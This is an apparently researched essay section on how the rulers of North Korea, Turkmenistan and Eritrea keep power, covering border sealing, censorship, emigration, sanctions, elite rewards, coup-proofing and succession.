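These rulers' treatment of their own people seldom led foreign governments to use force against them. The clearest example is the 1991 war against Saddam, in which an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait and then stopped. When Iraqis in the south rose against him in the weeks that followed, his troops killed tens of thousands of people, and the coalition forces nearby did not intervene. The United States, Britain and France protected the Kurds in the north, but the Security Council resolution they relied on described the flood of refugees across Iraq's borders as a threat to international peace.

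The Americans justified their 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly by alleging that Saddam had banned weapons. In Venezuela they accused Maduro of drug trafficking, and Donald Trump's early demands on Maduro's successor were mostly about oil. Trump also chose to work with Maduro's deputy rather than María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, whose movement claims to have won the 2024 election. According to WTOP News' *Delcy Rodríguez asume formalmente como presidenta encargada* (2026), a CNN report in Spanish, he said Machado did not have her country's support or respect.

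Libya in 2011 is the main exception. The Security Council authorized force to protect civilians as Gaddafi's army advanced on rebel-held Benghazi. But conditions for intervention were unusually favorable. Gaddafi had quarreled with most of his neighbors, the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, rebels already held part of the country, and he had no ally willing to veto the resolution. Russia and China abstained, then complained that the air campaign had gone beyond protecting civilians. They cited Libya when they vetoed resolutions on Syria soon afterward, so the intervention may have made another less likely.

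In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that officials in North Korea had committed crimes against humanity, and in 2016 another commission concluded the same about officials in Eritrea. Both commissions asked the Security Council to refer the country they had investigated to the International Criminal Court, but it has referred neither. China and Russia would almost certainly veto a referral of North Korea.

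### Containing aggression and sheltering exiles

Rivals have been much better at limiting what these rulers do abroad. North Korea has not invaded the South since the armistice of 1953, and the American troops and the alliance behind them are the most likely reason. It has attacked in smaller ways:

- In 1968 its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in Seoul.
- In 1983 its agents bombed a South Korean delegation in Rangoon, killing 17 of its members.
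- In 1987 two of its agents blew up a South Korean airliner with 115 people aboard.
- In 2010 an international investigation found that a North Korean torpedo had sunk a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors. North Korea denied it.

South Korea and the United States did not go to war over any of these attacks, for the same reasons they have not invaded the North since 1953. Mutual deterrence has prevented a second Korean War, and it has also let Kim and his predecessors get away with a good deal of violence short of war.

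Eritrea's record is more mixed. After its troops took one of the Hanish Islands in the Red Sea from Yemen in 1995, both countries accepted arbitration. The tribunal awarded the main islands to Yemen in 1998, and Isaias withdrew. He was already at war with Ethiopia by then, so he had good reason not to keep a second enemy. Ethiopia's army kept most of his forces tied down on the border from 2000 to 2018. The peace between the two governments, which won Abiy a Nobel Prize, removed one of the strongest restraints on Isaias, so he could send troops into Tigray at Abiy's side in 2020.

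Rival states also give refuge to people who escape. South Korea grants citizenship to North Koreans and has taken in more than 34,000. Arrivals fell from 2,914 in 2009 to 236 in 2024. Kim's tighter border controls explain much of the fall, and China sends back the North Koreans it catches. Exiles are not entirely safe in the South. Greitens describes threatening phone calls to North Koreans in Seoul, and more severe measures that include assassination.

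Rival states can also stop protecting refugees once they make peace. Ethiopia took in well over 100,000 Eritreans while the two governments were enemies. In 2020, two years after the peace, it stopped automatically recognizing all new arrivals as refugees. That November, Eritrean soldiers entered Tigray, and over the next two months they attacked two refugee camps there and forced many of the refugees back to Eritrea.

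## Does isolation weaken these rulers or protect them?

Governments usually cut ties with a dictator to weaken him, but a dictator may also cut ties himself, because foreign contact can loosen his hold on his people. North Korea has had both kinds of isolation. The UN banned most of its legal exports in 2016 and 2017, and Kim Jong Un sealed the border in 2020. Turkmenistan's rulers have imposed nearly all of their country's isolation themselves. It has never faced UN sanctions, but the authorities block much of the internet and often stop citizens from boarding flights abroad.

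### Linkage and leverage

The usual framework for thinking about foreign ties comes from Levitsky and Way's *International Linkage and Democratization* (2005). Leverage is how much foreign pressure can hurt a government. Linkage is the density of a country's ties to the United States, the European Union and the institutions they lead, including trade, migration, study abroad and news. Levitsky and Way found that leverage alone seldom brought democracy after the Cold War, while linkage had a subtler but more consistent effect.

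In December 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of countries invited to membership talks, largely because of the way Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar governed. Many Slovaks wanted to join the EU, so his opponents could campaign on its decision. They had legal parties and a private television station, and civic groups with foreign funding urged people to vote. In the September 1998 election the opposition won enough seats to form a government without him. The EU's decision led to Mečiar's loss of power only because Slovaks who cared about it had ways to act on it.

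North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea have no legal opposition, independent broadcaster or competitive election through which foreign disapproval could weaken their rulers. Levitsky and Way built their theory around regimes that hold unfair elections an opposition can still win, so it applies to these three only by extension. Western leverage is also weak, because China trades with all three and Eritrea's president, Isaias Afwerki, turned away most foreign aid long ago.

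Eritrea has one strong tie to the West, its large diaspora, which might have spread democratic ideas at home. But exiles can't safely return to found a newspaper or a party, and the government can put pressure on them by punishing their relatives for what they say abroad.

North Korea's reaction to the UN commission of inquiry in 2014 shows what censure can do when foreign critics have no allies inside the country. *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a ten-year review by the UN human rights office, reports that North Korea rejected the commission's findings but invited the UN's human rights chief to visit and began to discuss technical help. It reversed several of these steps after the Security Council put its human rights record on the agenda that December, and no North Korean could publicly object.

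Some smaller changes have lasted longer. Former detainees told OHCHR that guards had become slightly less violent, and that prisons had installed cameras and introduced a complaints procedure. Food and medical care had not improved, and complaining was still dangerous. Foreign criticism may have contributed, but nobody outside the government knows why it made these changes.

In *External Influence and Democratization* (2014), a study of Ukraine and Belarus, Tolstrup objects that Levitsky and Way overlook the power of domestic elites, whom he calls "gatekeeper elites", to increase or reduce their country's foreign ties. The objection matters for North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea because their lack of linkage is partly their rulers' choice.

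### How Kim closed the border

After the UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017, China tightened controls on trade and travel on its side of the border. Kim went much further in January 2020, when he closed the border to keep out COVID-19. Guards later had standing orders to shoot any person or animal that approached without permission.

Human Rights Watch (2024) studied satellite images of 321 kilometers of the northern border, about a quarter of its length. By 2023 North Korea had built almost 500 kilometers of new fence there, much of it in double rows. The BBC's *Images show North Korea sealing its border with China* reports that it had also strengthened another 260 kilometers of existing fence. Human Rights Watch counted 6,820 guard posts and other security facilities, 20 times as many as in 2019, or one for every 110 meters of new or improved fence.

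The closure badly harmed ordinary people. A former trader from the border province of Ryanggang told Human Rights Watch that one smuggler fed 11 people. Routine immunization covered more than 96 percent of children before the pandemic and less than 42 percent by mid-2021, according to OHCHR, and in 2022 there were no vaccines left. Many escapees said that people had died of hunger between 2021 and 2023.

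Kim accepted those costs, and in return he regained control over the border, the markets, internal travel and information, all of which had been slipping from the state since the 1990s. The partial reopening in 2023 was mainly for trade with China. Goods and state-approved workers can cross again, but escape is still extremely difficult. South Korea's Unification Ministry publishes the number of North Koreans who reach the South:

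| Year | Arrivals in South Korea |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,914 |
| 2019 | 1,047 |
| 2020 | 229 |
| 2021 | 63 |
| 2022 | 67 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 236 |

Arrivals had already fallen by almost two-thirds before the pandemic. Fahy (2025), in *A New Low for North Korean Human Rights*, notes that 63 arrivals was the lowest number since the 1990s famine, and that landmines killed several people who tried to cross in 2023. Even these figures overstate recent escapes, because many arrivals had lived in China for years.

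### Who may watch, read and travel

In December 2020 North Korea passed a Law on Rejecting Reactionary Thought and Culture, which allows the death penalty for some offenses involving foreign films, music and books. A 2023 law bans South Korean ways of speaking, such as a young woman calling her boyfriend *oppa* ("older brother"). Before the pandemic, people the police caught with foreign films could often pay a bribe, or sit through political lectures and go home. Since then, OHCHR reports, punishments have become much harsher, and authorities have publicly executed people for distributing foreign media. A task force called Group 109 searches homes, computers and radios without warrants.

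Turkmenistan relies more on blocking the internet. American computer scientists tested 15.5 million domain names in 2022 and found more than 122,000 of them blocked there. The filters were so crude that they would also block millions of unrelated sites. Many people use virtual private networks, which disguise what a user is looking at, but the authorities hunt for these and block them too. Exile journalists report that officials sell ways around the blocks, which would make censorship a source of income for the people who run it.

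Turkmens no longer need exit visas, but border officers can turn travelers back without giving a reason. For years Turkmen consulates refused to replace expired passports, so a Turkmen worker in Istanbul had to either go home for a new one and risk not getting out again, or stay in Türkiye illegally. Foreign governments sometimes help with these controls. Türkiye ended visa-free entry for Turkmens in September 2022, reportedly because Turkmenistan asked it to.

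Eritreans need an exit permit to leave, and the government rarely gives one to people of national service age. People whom border guards catch can spend months or years in detention without trial. The information ministry runs the country's only newspapers, radio and television, and a state company provides internet service, which is slow and scarce. But many households in Asmara have satellite dishes, and exiles in Paris have broadcast to the country on Radio Erena since 2009. Many Eritreans therefore know a good deal about life elsewhere, and Isaias depends more on conscription and the fear of arrest than on keeping them ignorant.

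### Emigration as an outlet

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the unhappy members of any organization can either leave or complain, and that when leaving is easy, fewer people stay to complain. A dictator can therefore benefit from emigration, because young and dissatisfied people are often the most willing both to leave and to protest.

Emigration can also hurt a regime, as it did in East Germany. About three million people had left by 1961, including so many doctors, engineers and young workers that the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. In 1989 thousands more escaped through Hungary. Their departure encouraged protests by those who stayed, and the regime collapsed within months.

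Eritrea has lost an unusually large share of its people. The UN refugee agency counts more than 679,000 Eritrean refugees and asylum seekers, nearly one for every five people still in the country. They can't join a mutiny or a demonstration at home, and those who send money to relatives there also supply the state with foreign currency.

The government still worries about losing soldiers and skilled workers. When the border with Ethiopia opened in September 2018, the number of Eritreans seeking refuge there rose from about 50 a day to nearly 400. Eritrea had closed the official crossings again by April 2019. So many national soccer players have sought asylum on foreign trips that observers suspected this was why Eritrea withdrew from World Cup qualifying in 2023. Isaias seems to want emigration to be possible but dangerous, so that the most determined people leave and the army keeps the rest.

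The figures for Turkmenistan are much less reliable. In 2019 RFE/RL, citing an unnamed official, reported that almost 1.9 million people had left in ten years. That would be more than a quarter of the official population, but nobody has been able to verify it. In 2022 more than 100,000 Turkmens had residence permits in Türkiye alone, not counting those there illegally. Emigration moved some of the discontent abroad. From 2020, migrants in Istanbul protested against the Berdymukhamedovs, which hardly anyone dares to do at home, and the Turkmen authorities responded by threatening the protesters' relatives.

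North Korea lets out too few people for emigration to relieve much discontent. The 34,000 who have reached the South since the 1950s equal about one in 760 of the North's present population. They matter more as a source of money and news. Many send cash through brokers, who keep 30 percent or more, and call relatives who use smuggled Chinese phones near the border. One woman told Human Rights Watch that she could speak to her relatives at least two or three times a month until 2019, but only once every two months between 2020 and mid-2022.

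### Sanctions as a reason for loyalty

Rulers can also use isolation in their propaganda. In 1967 the sociologist Johan Galtung argued that outside pressure may unite a country behind its government, which political scientists call a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. In *Claims to legitimacy count*, Grauvogel and von Soest (2014) looked for this effect in 120 episodes of sanctions on authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 2011. They used an expert survey to judge how strongly each regime claimed a right to rule, for example through ideology or a war of liberation.

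Their method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, identifies combinations of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome. Researchers score each case from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to a category. If a regime scores 0.9 for strong claims to legitimacy and 0.8 for weak ties to the country imposing sanctions, its score for the combination is the lower of the two, 0.8. If that combination is enough to keep regimes in place, each regime's score for persistence should be at least as high as its score for the combination.

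Suppose three regimes score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 for the combination and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 for persistence. The third breaks the rule because its combination score is higher than its persistence score. To measure how well the three fit the rule, researchers add the lower score from each pair (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.0) and divide by the sum of the combination scores (2.3). The result, called consistency, is 0.87, where 1 is a perfect fit.

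Grauvogel and von Soest found that sanctions strengthened authoritarian rule when a regime had strong claims to legitimacy and few economic and social ties to the country imposing them. In a 2013 version of the study, *Claims to Legitimacy Matter*, they add that this happened most often under comprehensive sanctions, which affect the whole population. In *Sanctions can be counter-productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes*, a summary for general readers, they suggest three ways it can happen:

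- **The elite sticks together.** Some officials in Zimbabwe asked the EU to keep them on its sanctions list, because colleagues might call them sell-outs if it removed them.
- **Criticism looks like treason.** Uzbekistan's government accused its main opposition party of sacrificing the nation for Western support.
- **The public believes the story.** This is more likely where the government controls the media and few people have contacts in the sanctioning country.

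The method can't show how much loyalty the sanctions added, and it depends heavily on how researchers score the cases. Chicago Policy Review's *Making Sanctions Toothless* (2014) notes that Grauvogel and von Soest found legitimacy and repression very hard to measure. Experts can judge what a regime claims but can't see whether its people agree. Von Soest wrote in his later review that experiments seldom find that outside pressure alone causes a rally. Vladimir Putin's popularity soared in 2014 because of the annexation of Crimea, and the later confrontation with the West did little to raise it further.

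### Do North Korea and Eritrea fit?

North Korea and Eritrea both make the kind of claims the theory requires. North Korea teaches that the Kims saved the nation from Japan and the United States, and in October 2020 Kim Jong Un blamed shortages partly on sanctions. Eritrea's leaders won a 30-year war of independence. They answered sanctions by presenting the country as a model of authentic African liberation, according to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute. Both countries also have weak economic ties to the West. Researchers studied both closely, along with six other countries, for GIGA's *Ineffective Sanctions?*, the wider project that includes the 2014 article.

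The sanctions fit less well, because Eritrea's UN sanctions were an arms embargo, not a comprehensive trade ban, and the broad UN bans on North Korean exports came after the data end in 2011. Strong claims to legitimacy should also let a government rule with milder repression, such as censorship in place of violence, but North Korea runs political prison camps and Eritrea holds thousands of people without trial. Peksen explains the Kims' survival through rewards for a small elite and repression of everyone else, which does not require most people to believe the government's claims.

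The best evidence of real loyalty comes from Eritreans abroad. In February 2010 thousands of them marched against the UN sanctions in Western cities, where the government could not jail them for staying home. The embassies and the ruling party mobilize such crowds through their networks, and some marchers may have feared for relatives in Eritrea, but many older exiles are proud of the independence war and still support Isaias. Younger refugees often feel differently. In 2023 opponents of the government attacked pro-government festivals in Germany and Sweden, and dozens of people were hurt in Stockholm.

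If the UN sanctions on Eritrea had been an important source of loyalty to Isaias, he should have become weaker after the UN lifted them in 2018, and there is no sign that he did. He still had the police and national service, and he could later point to tension with Ethiopia as a new foreign threat.

### What foreign films and markets changed

North Koreans know much more about the outside world than they did in the 1990s. Smugglers brought in South Korean dramas on DVDs, and later on USB sticks and memory cards that are easy to hide. South Korean and American stations broadcast news by radio at night. Market traders sold the dramas and the players along with food and clothes.

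Markets also changed how people earn a living. Men and unmarried women must work in state jobs that often pay little or nothing, so some pay their employer to let them stay away and trade instead. Married women are exempt from state jobs, and many became their family's main earner. According to OHCHR, trading gave them some economic independence but left them open to extortion and sexual violence by officials, since private trade was never fully legal.

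South Korea's Unification Ministry published the largest survey on these changes in February 2024, based on interviews with 6,351 escapees over a decade. About 8 percent of those who left before 2000 had watched foreign videos in the North, compared with 83 percent of those who left between 2016 and 2020. Among the later group, 72 percent said they had never received food rations from the state. More than half said they had disapproved of rule by the Kim family while they still lived there.

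Escapees are a poor sample of the population, however. Roughly three-quarters come from two provinces on the Chinese border that contain about an eighth of the population, and most are women. If 90 percent of people in those provinces had seen foreign videos but only 40 percent elsewhere had, a survey of escapees would find 78 percent, while the true national figure would be 46 percent. People who dislike the government are also more likely to leave, and those who have settled in South Korea may misremember their old opinions or say what they think their hosts want to hear.

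The trend over time is better evidence than any single percentage, because most of these biases affected the earlier escapees too. The few answers from inside the country point the same way. In 2016 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, arranged interviews with 36 people in North Korea. Thirty-five of them said people they knew complained or joked about the government in private.

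Evidence since 2020 is much thinner because so few people have escaped. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 147 North Koreans, of whom only 32 knew about recent conditions, and said the sample was not comprehensive. OHCHR interviewed 314 people who had left since 2014 and reported that North Koreans still watch banned media despite the greater risk.

### Why has so little changed politically?

Markets and foreign films have produced no organized opposition in North Korea that outsiders know of. A woman who watches South Korean dramas may suspect that her neighbors do too, but she can't know which of them would join a protest and which would report her. Neighborhood units watch households and everyone must attend weekly self-criticism sessions, so any group that tried to organize would have to recruit strangers under surveillance.

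Bribery also gives officials a reason to keep the system going. An officer who takes money from smugglers profits from the ban on smuggling, and the smugglers would rather pay him than confront him. Almost all the former senior officials whom OHCHR interviewed said they could not avoid taking bribes, because their pay was low and they had to raise money for their own offices. Corruption weakened the state's controls and made people's lives easier, but it gave neither those who took bribes nor those who paid them much reason to challenge the regime.

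North Korea's market traders came closest to a political victory after November 2009, when the government replaced the currency and limited how much old money each household could exchange. This wiped out many traders' savings. Prices soared and people complained openly. Within weeks the government raised the limits, and in early 2010 it let the markets operate freely again. South Korean media reported that the government had executed the official it blamed. Public anger forced Kim Jong Il to retreat on an economic policy, but it didn't threaten his position.

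OHCHR reports that since 2020 his son's government has shortened market hours, taken over most grain sales and restricted private trade in medicine. That makes people more dependent on state shops and removes some of the places where they met and traded films. Kim would hardly have gone to so much trouble and expense if he thought outside culture and private trade were harmless.

Foreign governments have meanwhile been sending less outside information into North Korea. In mid-2025 South Korea turned off its loudspeakers at the border, and its intelligence service stopped the radio and television broadcasts it had aimed at the North for decades. American funding cuts also shut down most of Radio Free Asia's broadcasts that year. Seoul wanted to ease tension with Pyongyang, and Washington wanted to shrink its foreign broadcasting, but both decisions made it easier for Kim to keep North Koreans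 isolated.

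## Whom do these rulers still depend on, and can outsiders reach them?

Ordinary people in North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea have no safe way to organize against their rulers, so the people best placed to remove each ruler are those who guard him and run his government. Each ruler needs soldiers, police and informers to control the population, and a much smaller group of senior officials to command them.

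### How many people does each ruler need?

| | North Korea | Turkmenistan | Eritrea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active soldiers | About 1.28 million | About 36,500 | About 200,000 |
| Share of the population | 5% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Troops that guard the ruler | Guard Command, about 50,000; Pyongyang Defense Command, about 70,000 | Presidential guard, size unknown | No reliable figure |
| Senior elite | 200 to 5,000 people | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
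| Main rewards for the elite | Housing in Pyongyang, better food, gifts, trading posts | State posts, contracts, cheap dollars | Posts, military businesses, smuggling |

The troop estimates come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which has long put Eritrea's army at about 200,000. The other North Korean figures come from Byman and Lind (2010), *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, the standard account of how the Kims hold on to power. Its estimate of the elite spans a wide range because it depends on how many officers, party officials and bureaucrats are thought able to influence the choice of a ruler. Including protected relatives, who have no say in policy, would raise it to between one and three million. None of these figures includes the informers.

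Rewarding a small elite costs a ruler much less than providing for the people below it. If Kim spent $20,000 a year on each of 5,000 officials, the total would be $100 million. Feeding 1.28 million soldiers at $1 a day each would cost about $467 million a year. North Korea reduces that cost by having soldiers farm, and many of them eat badly.

Kim can reward officials without much cash by deciding which agencies may import or export particular goods. These licenses are valuable because prices differ so much across the border. If a ton of mushrooms costs $2,000 in North Korea and sells for $5,000 in China, the license is worth up to $3,000 a ton to its holder. Bertelsmann Stiftung calls trade licenses one of Kim's most powerful means of keeping the elite dependent on him. Since 2012 he has moved some of them from the army to the cabinet and his own court. The UN bans of 2016 and 2017 must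 have made many coal and seafood licenses nearly worthless for legal trade, but outsiders saw no revolt among the agencies that held them.

Turkmenistan's army is much smaller than North Korea's, so its rulers rely more on civilians who fear losing a state job. Soldiers can replace those civilians, as in 2004, when Saparmurat Niyazov dismissed about 15,000 nurses and other health workers and sent conscripts to do much of their work. In Eritrea, conscripts are paid little, while senior officers can profit from military businesses. UN monitors accused one general on the western border of making money from smuggling people and goods.

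### How the Kims prevent revolts and coups

Byman and Lind identify six methods the North Korean regime uses to stay in power. Three mainly prevent popular revolt: restrictive social policy, control of ideas, and force. Kim Il Sung took land and factories from their owners and suppressed the churches, which left no business class or clergy to lead an opposition. The party runs every permitted organization, including a youth league. By one estimate, political lessons take up about 35 percent of elementary schooling and 40 percent of university study.

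North Korean officials may imprison or banish the parents, children and cousins of someone they suspect of disloyalty, so even a person willing to risk his own life has reason to obey. The political camps may have held 200,000 people in 2010. The state also sorts citizens by family background into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes, which affect where they live and what work they get. During the famine, residents of Pyongyang sometimes received twice the rations of people in the provinces.

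The other three methods (rewards, manipulation of foreign governments and coup-proofing) mainly protect the Kims from their own officers and officials. Much of the money for rewards came from a party office known as Room 39, which handled exports of gold and other valuable goods and reportedly ran smuggling and counterfeiting operations. Some also came from foreign governments. Byman and Lind estimated that North Korea had used its nuclear program to obtain over $6 billion in aid from South Korea, the United States, China and Japan since the late 1990s.

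Nuclear weapons also give the generals prestige while many of their soldiers are hungry and their tanks are old. If the Kims want the weapons partly for that reason, an American promise not to attack would remove only some of their motives for keeping them.

Kim Jong Il guarded against coups partly by giving sensitive posts to relatives and to fellow graduates of an elite school, who made up 30 percent of the Politburo. Several security agencies watched the army and each other, and each reported to him through a different channel. The Guard Command had its own tanks, artillery and aircraft. An officer planning a coup would have had to hide it from rival agencies and then defeat troops whose main job was to stop coups. The Guard Command's role is hard to reconcile with Song and Wright's finding that the Kims created no guard force of their own.

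Byman and Lind admit that their argument may partly reverse cause and effect, since perhaps only a strong regime can use these methods. Their comparisons also look weaker now than they did in 2010, because they drew much of their supporting evidence from Arab dictatorships, and within about 18 months popular uprisings had removed the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. The Kims' methods make revolts and coups less likely, but similar methods failed in Tunisia and Egypt, where the army would not save the president.

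Coup-proofing can weaken an army. Officers chosen for loyalty may command badly, and units that seldom communicate can't coordinate in battle. A ruler who fears invasion therefore has reason to let his army become competent, even if that makes it more dangerous to him. Hostile neighbors may limit how far he can weaken his officers, although nuclear weapons make Kim less dependent on a competent army.

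### The same methods in Turkmenistan and Eritrea

The rulers of both countries adopted restrictive social policies much like the Kims'. Niyazov cut a year from schooling and shortened university courses to two years, which left fewer educated people who might challenge him. In the years after students protested in 2001, Isaias stopped new admissions to the University of Asmara, Eritrea's only university, and replaced it with scattered colleges. His government permits only four religious groups. In 2006 it removed the patriarch of the Eritrean Orthodox Church, who had objected to government interference, and kept him under house arrest until he died in 2022.

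The regimes differ more in how they control ideas. Niyazov made his own book, the *Ruhnama*, required reading in schools and part of the driving test, and Gurbanguly Berdymukhamedov built a cult of his own. Isaias has few statues, and Eritrean propaganda celebrates the independence war and its dead more than it celebrates him, which may make it easier for Eritreans to honor the war while hating the president.

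All three governments punish relatives, but Eritrea sometimes does so to recover conscripts and deter officials from fleeing. Late in 2012 the information minister, Ali Abdu, fled abroad. The authorities arrested his father, his brother and his 15-year-old daughter Ciham, an American citizen, who was trying to leave. Her family has had no confirmed news of her since.

Turkmenistan's rulers rely heavily on dismissals to prevent coups. Niyazov purged the security service in the spring of 2002, and in December 2019 state television showed a former interior minister in handcuffs. Isaias divided Eritrea into military zones under generals who often had more power than the civilian governors. In 2012 his government began giving rifles to civilians in a "People's Army", which patrolled towns separately from the regular army. Neither country is known to have anything on the scale of North Korea's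 Guard Command.

### When insiders turned, or the ruler thought they had

The men accused of attacking President Niyazov's motorcade in Turkmenistan in November 2002 had worked for him. They included Shikhmuradov, a former foreign minister, and men who had run the central bank or served as ambassadors. Some exiles say Niyazov staged the attack, while others say the plotters meant to capture him and make him resign. Turkmenistan accused Uzbekistan of helping Shikhmuradov cross the border, searched the Uzbek embassy and expelled the ambassador. Uzbekistan denied taking part, and nobody has produced good evidence that it did. Some of the accused had taken refuge abroad, where they could plan but were cut off from the officers they needed.

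On January 21, 2013, about a hundred Eritrean soldiers seized the information ministry in Asmara. They made the director of state television read a statement demanding the release of political prisoners and the enforcement of the constitution, but the broadcast was cut off almost at once. The rest of the army did not join them, and the occupation ended that day. Senior party and military figures were among those arrested afterward. The demands repeated much of the 2001 letter from Isaias's colleagues, so the soldiers had reasons of their own, and no evidence has emerged that a foreign government helped them. Nothing connects the mutiny to the UN arms embargo, which was then three years old.

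In December 2013, guards led Jang Song Thaek, Kim Jong Un's uncle by marriage, out of a North Korean party meeting in front of cameras, and he was dead within days. Byman and Lind had named him among the relatives trusted with sensitive posts. State media said he had confessed to planning a coup with friends in the army once the economy got worse. South Korea's intelligence chief instead told lawmakers that the cause was a quarrel over profits from coal and other businesses. A confession under those conditions proves nothing, so there may have been no plot. But Jang had followers and income of his own, which made him a possible rival whatever he intended.

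In 2018 the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that Jang had told China's president, Hu Jintao, in 2012 that he wanted Kim's half-brother to rule, and that a senior Chinese official had leaked this to Pyongyang. The story is unconfirmed, but if it is true, Jang's approach to a foreign government contributed to his execution.

Rafael Trujillo's assassins had American contacts and a few American weapons. Foreign diplomats in Pyongyang, Asmara and Ashgabat have much less chance to build such contacts, because officials there know that an unexplained conversation with a foreigner can look like treason. In North Korea, the Ministry of State Security also closely watches the foreign contacts of anyone who trades abroad.

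### Do sanctions split insiders from the ruler?

Governments sanction individual officials partly in the hope that they will blame the ruler for their losses. An official with a house in London and children at school in Switzerland has something to lose, and somewhere to go if he breaks with the ruler. Byman and Lind recommended this kind of pressure for North Korea. They expected sanctions on the whole economy to fail because the Kims shift the hardship onto ordinary people, and they thought freezing foreign assets and blocking luxury goods had a better chance.

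The UN's 2006 ban on luxury exports to North Korea left each government to decide what counted as a luxury, and enforcement was poor. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, traced two armored Mercedes limousines that left the Netherlands in 2018 and passed through ports in China, Japan and South Korea before apparently reaching Kim by way of Russia. In February 2024 Vladimir Putin openly gave him a Russian limousine. The freeze on North Korean money at Banco Delta Asia angered Pyongyang but produced no visible quarrel within the elite.

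The American sanctions on Eritrea named General Filipos Woldeyohannes, security chief Abraha Kassa and Hagos Gebrehiwet, who runs the ruling party's economic affairs. None of the three is known to have broken with Isaias. The main sanctions were still in force when Hagos met Saudi officials on September 15, 2026, so they had not stopped him from representing the government to foreigners. Filipos is still sanctioned under the separate human rights program, according to allAfrica's *Eritrea's Coming Crisis*.

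Lifting sanctions on Eritrea might strain the elite more than imposing them did. Woldegiorgis (2026) argues in *Eritrea's Coming Crisis* that the people around Isaias may now start to compete for power and new opportunities. Officials with only one source of money must stay close to it, but foreign deals could give some of them their own income, as Jang Song Thaek had in North Korea. Woldegiorgis made this forecast less than a month after the sanctions ended, and Isaias has jailed rivals before.

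Sanctioned members of the elite have broken with their rulers in Venezuela and Russia. In February 2019 the United States sanctioned Manuel Cristopher Figuera, the head of Venezuela's intelligence service. He broke with Nicolás Maduro during a failed uprising on April 30, and Washington lifted its sanctions on him a week later as an example to others. The senior colleagues whom American officials expected to follow him stayed with Maduro. The European Union sanctioned Arkady Volozh, a founder of the Russian internet company Yandex, in 2022. He condemned the invasion of Ukraine in 2023 and came off the list the next year, but he was living in Israel and had already left his post at the company.

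Both men could get out, and both had reason to believe that the sanctions would end if they changed sides. A minister in Pyongyang can count on neither, and his relatives would be punished for his choice. Rulers can also compensate people they value. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema found that sanctioned Russian companies lost about a quarter of their revenue compared with similar companies, but that companies the government considered strategic did better than other sanctioned firms.

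North Korean officials who have escaped mostly describe motives other than sanctions. Ri Jong Ho, who worked for Room 39 in the Chinese port of Dalian, defected with his family in 2014 and later said that the purge of Jang Song Thaek and others had driven him to it. Thae Yong Ho, the deputy ambassador in London, left in 2016 with his wife and sons and said he wanted them to have a free life. Both men were abroad with their families, which matters more than whether a foreign government had sanctioned them. An offer of asylum can reach officials in that position, but it doesn't give the ruler's inner circle at home a reason to act.

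### When the ruler dies

A ruler's natural death seldom brings down his regime. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Personalist regimes are more fragile when someone overthrows the leader, because the people who remove him often remove his circle too. After a natural death, the same circle is still in place and has a strong incentive to agree on a replacement.

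Kim Il Sung died on July 8, 1994, the day American and North Korean negotiators opened a new round of nuclear talks in Geneva. His son, Kim Jong Il, had spent 14 years preparing to take over. He let the talks resume, and they produced the Agreed Framework in October. He made the army the main support of his rule and gave it more money and influence than the party. Outsiders got the deal his father had already offered, and the political system did not open.

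Byman and Lind had warned that Kim Jong Il was preparing North Korea's succession too late, and that his sudden death could divide the elite and perhaps end the regime. He died in December 2011, only 15 months after his son first appeared in public as a general. Kim Jong Un, then about 27, took over without open resistance. Within two years, five of the seven officials who had walked with him beside his father's hearse, including Jang, had lost their posts or influence. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that Kim Jong Un reduced the army's privileges and strengthened the Ministry of State Security and the party's Organization and Guidance Department, which controls appointments. The regime survived, but the short preparation may have made the purges bloodier.

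The United States briefly tested the new ruler, Kim Jong Un, with an aid deal. On February 29, 2012, North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States promised 240,000 tons of food aid. The deal collapsed within weeks, when North Korea tried to launch a satellite. North Korea has carried out four of its six nuclear tests under Kim.

A ruler depends most on a few armed men in his first days in power, and he has good reason to get rid of them later. When Turkmenistan's ruler, Niyazov, died in December 2006, the constitution made the speaker of parliament acting president. Prosecutors opened a criminal case against the speaker the same day, and the security council instead chose Gurbanguly Berdymukhamedov, the health minister and Niyazov's former dentist. The law barred an acting president from running for president, so the authorities changed it.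 Observers thought that the head of the presidential guard, Akmurad Rejepov, had arranged the succession. Berdymukhamedov dismissed Rejepov within months, and Rejepov reportedly received a 20-year sentence.

After Niyazov's death, Berdymukhamedov restored the year of school, longer university courses and pensions that Niyazov had cut. Foreign governments had criticized the cuts, but reversing them also won him some popularity at little risk. The prisoners who had disappeared remained missing.

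In 2022, Gurbanguly Berdymukhamedov gave up Turkmenistan's presidency a few months after his son Serdar turned 40, the minimum age for the office. Officials credited Serdar with 73 percent of the vote in the election that followed. Because Gurbanguly handed over power while he was alive, he could supervise the transfer and punish anyone who resisted. Keeping power after his father dies will be harder for Serdar.

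Kim Jong Un, now 42, seems to be preparing early for North Korea's next succession. South Korea's intelligence service said in 2024 that his daughter, Kim Ju Ae, was training to succeed him, and in September 2026 it told lawmakers that he had in effect designated her, according to International Business Times' *Kim Jong Un's Daughter Ju Ae Emerges as North Korea's Likely Heir*. She is about 13. The service has not established whether she has an older brother, but it said in December 2026 that any such brother would not be in line to succeed, as The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026) reports.

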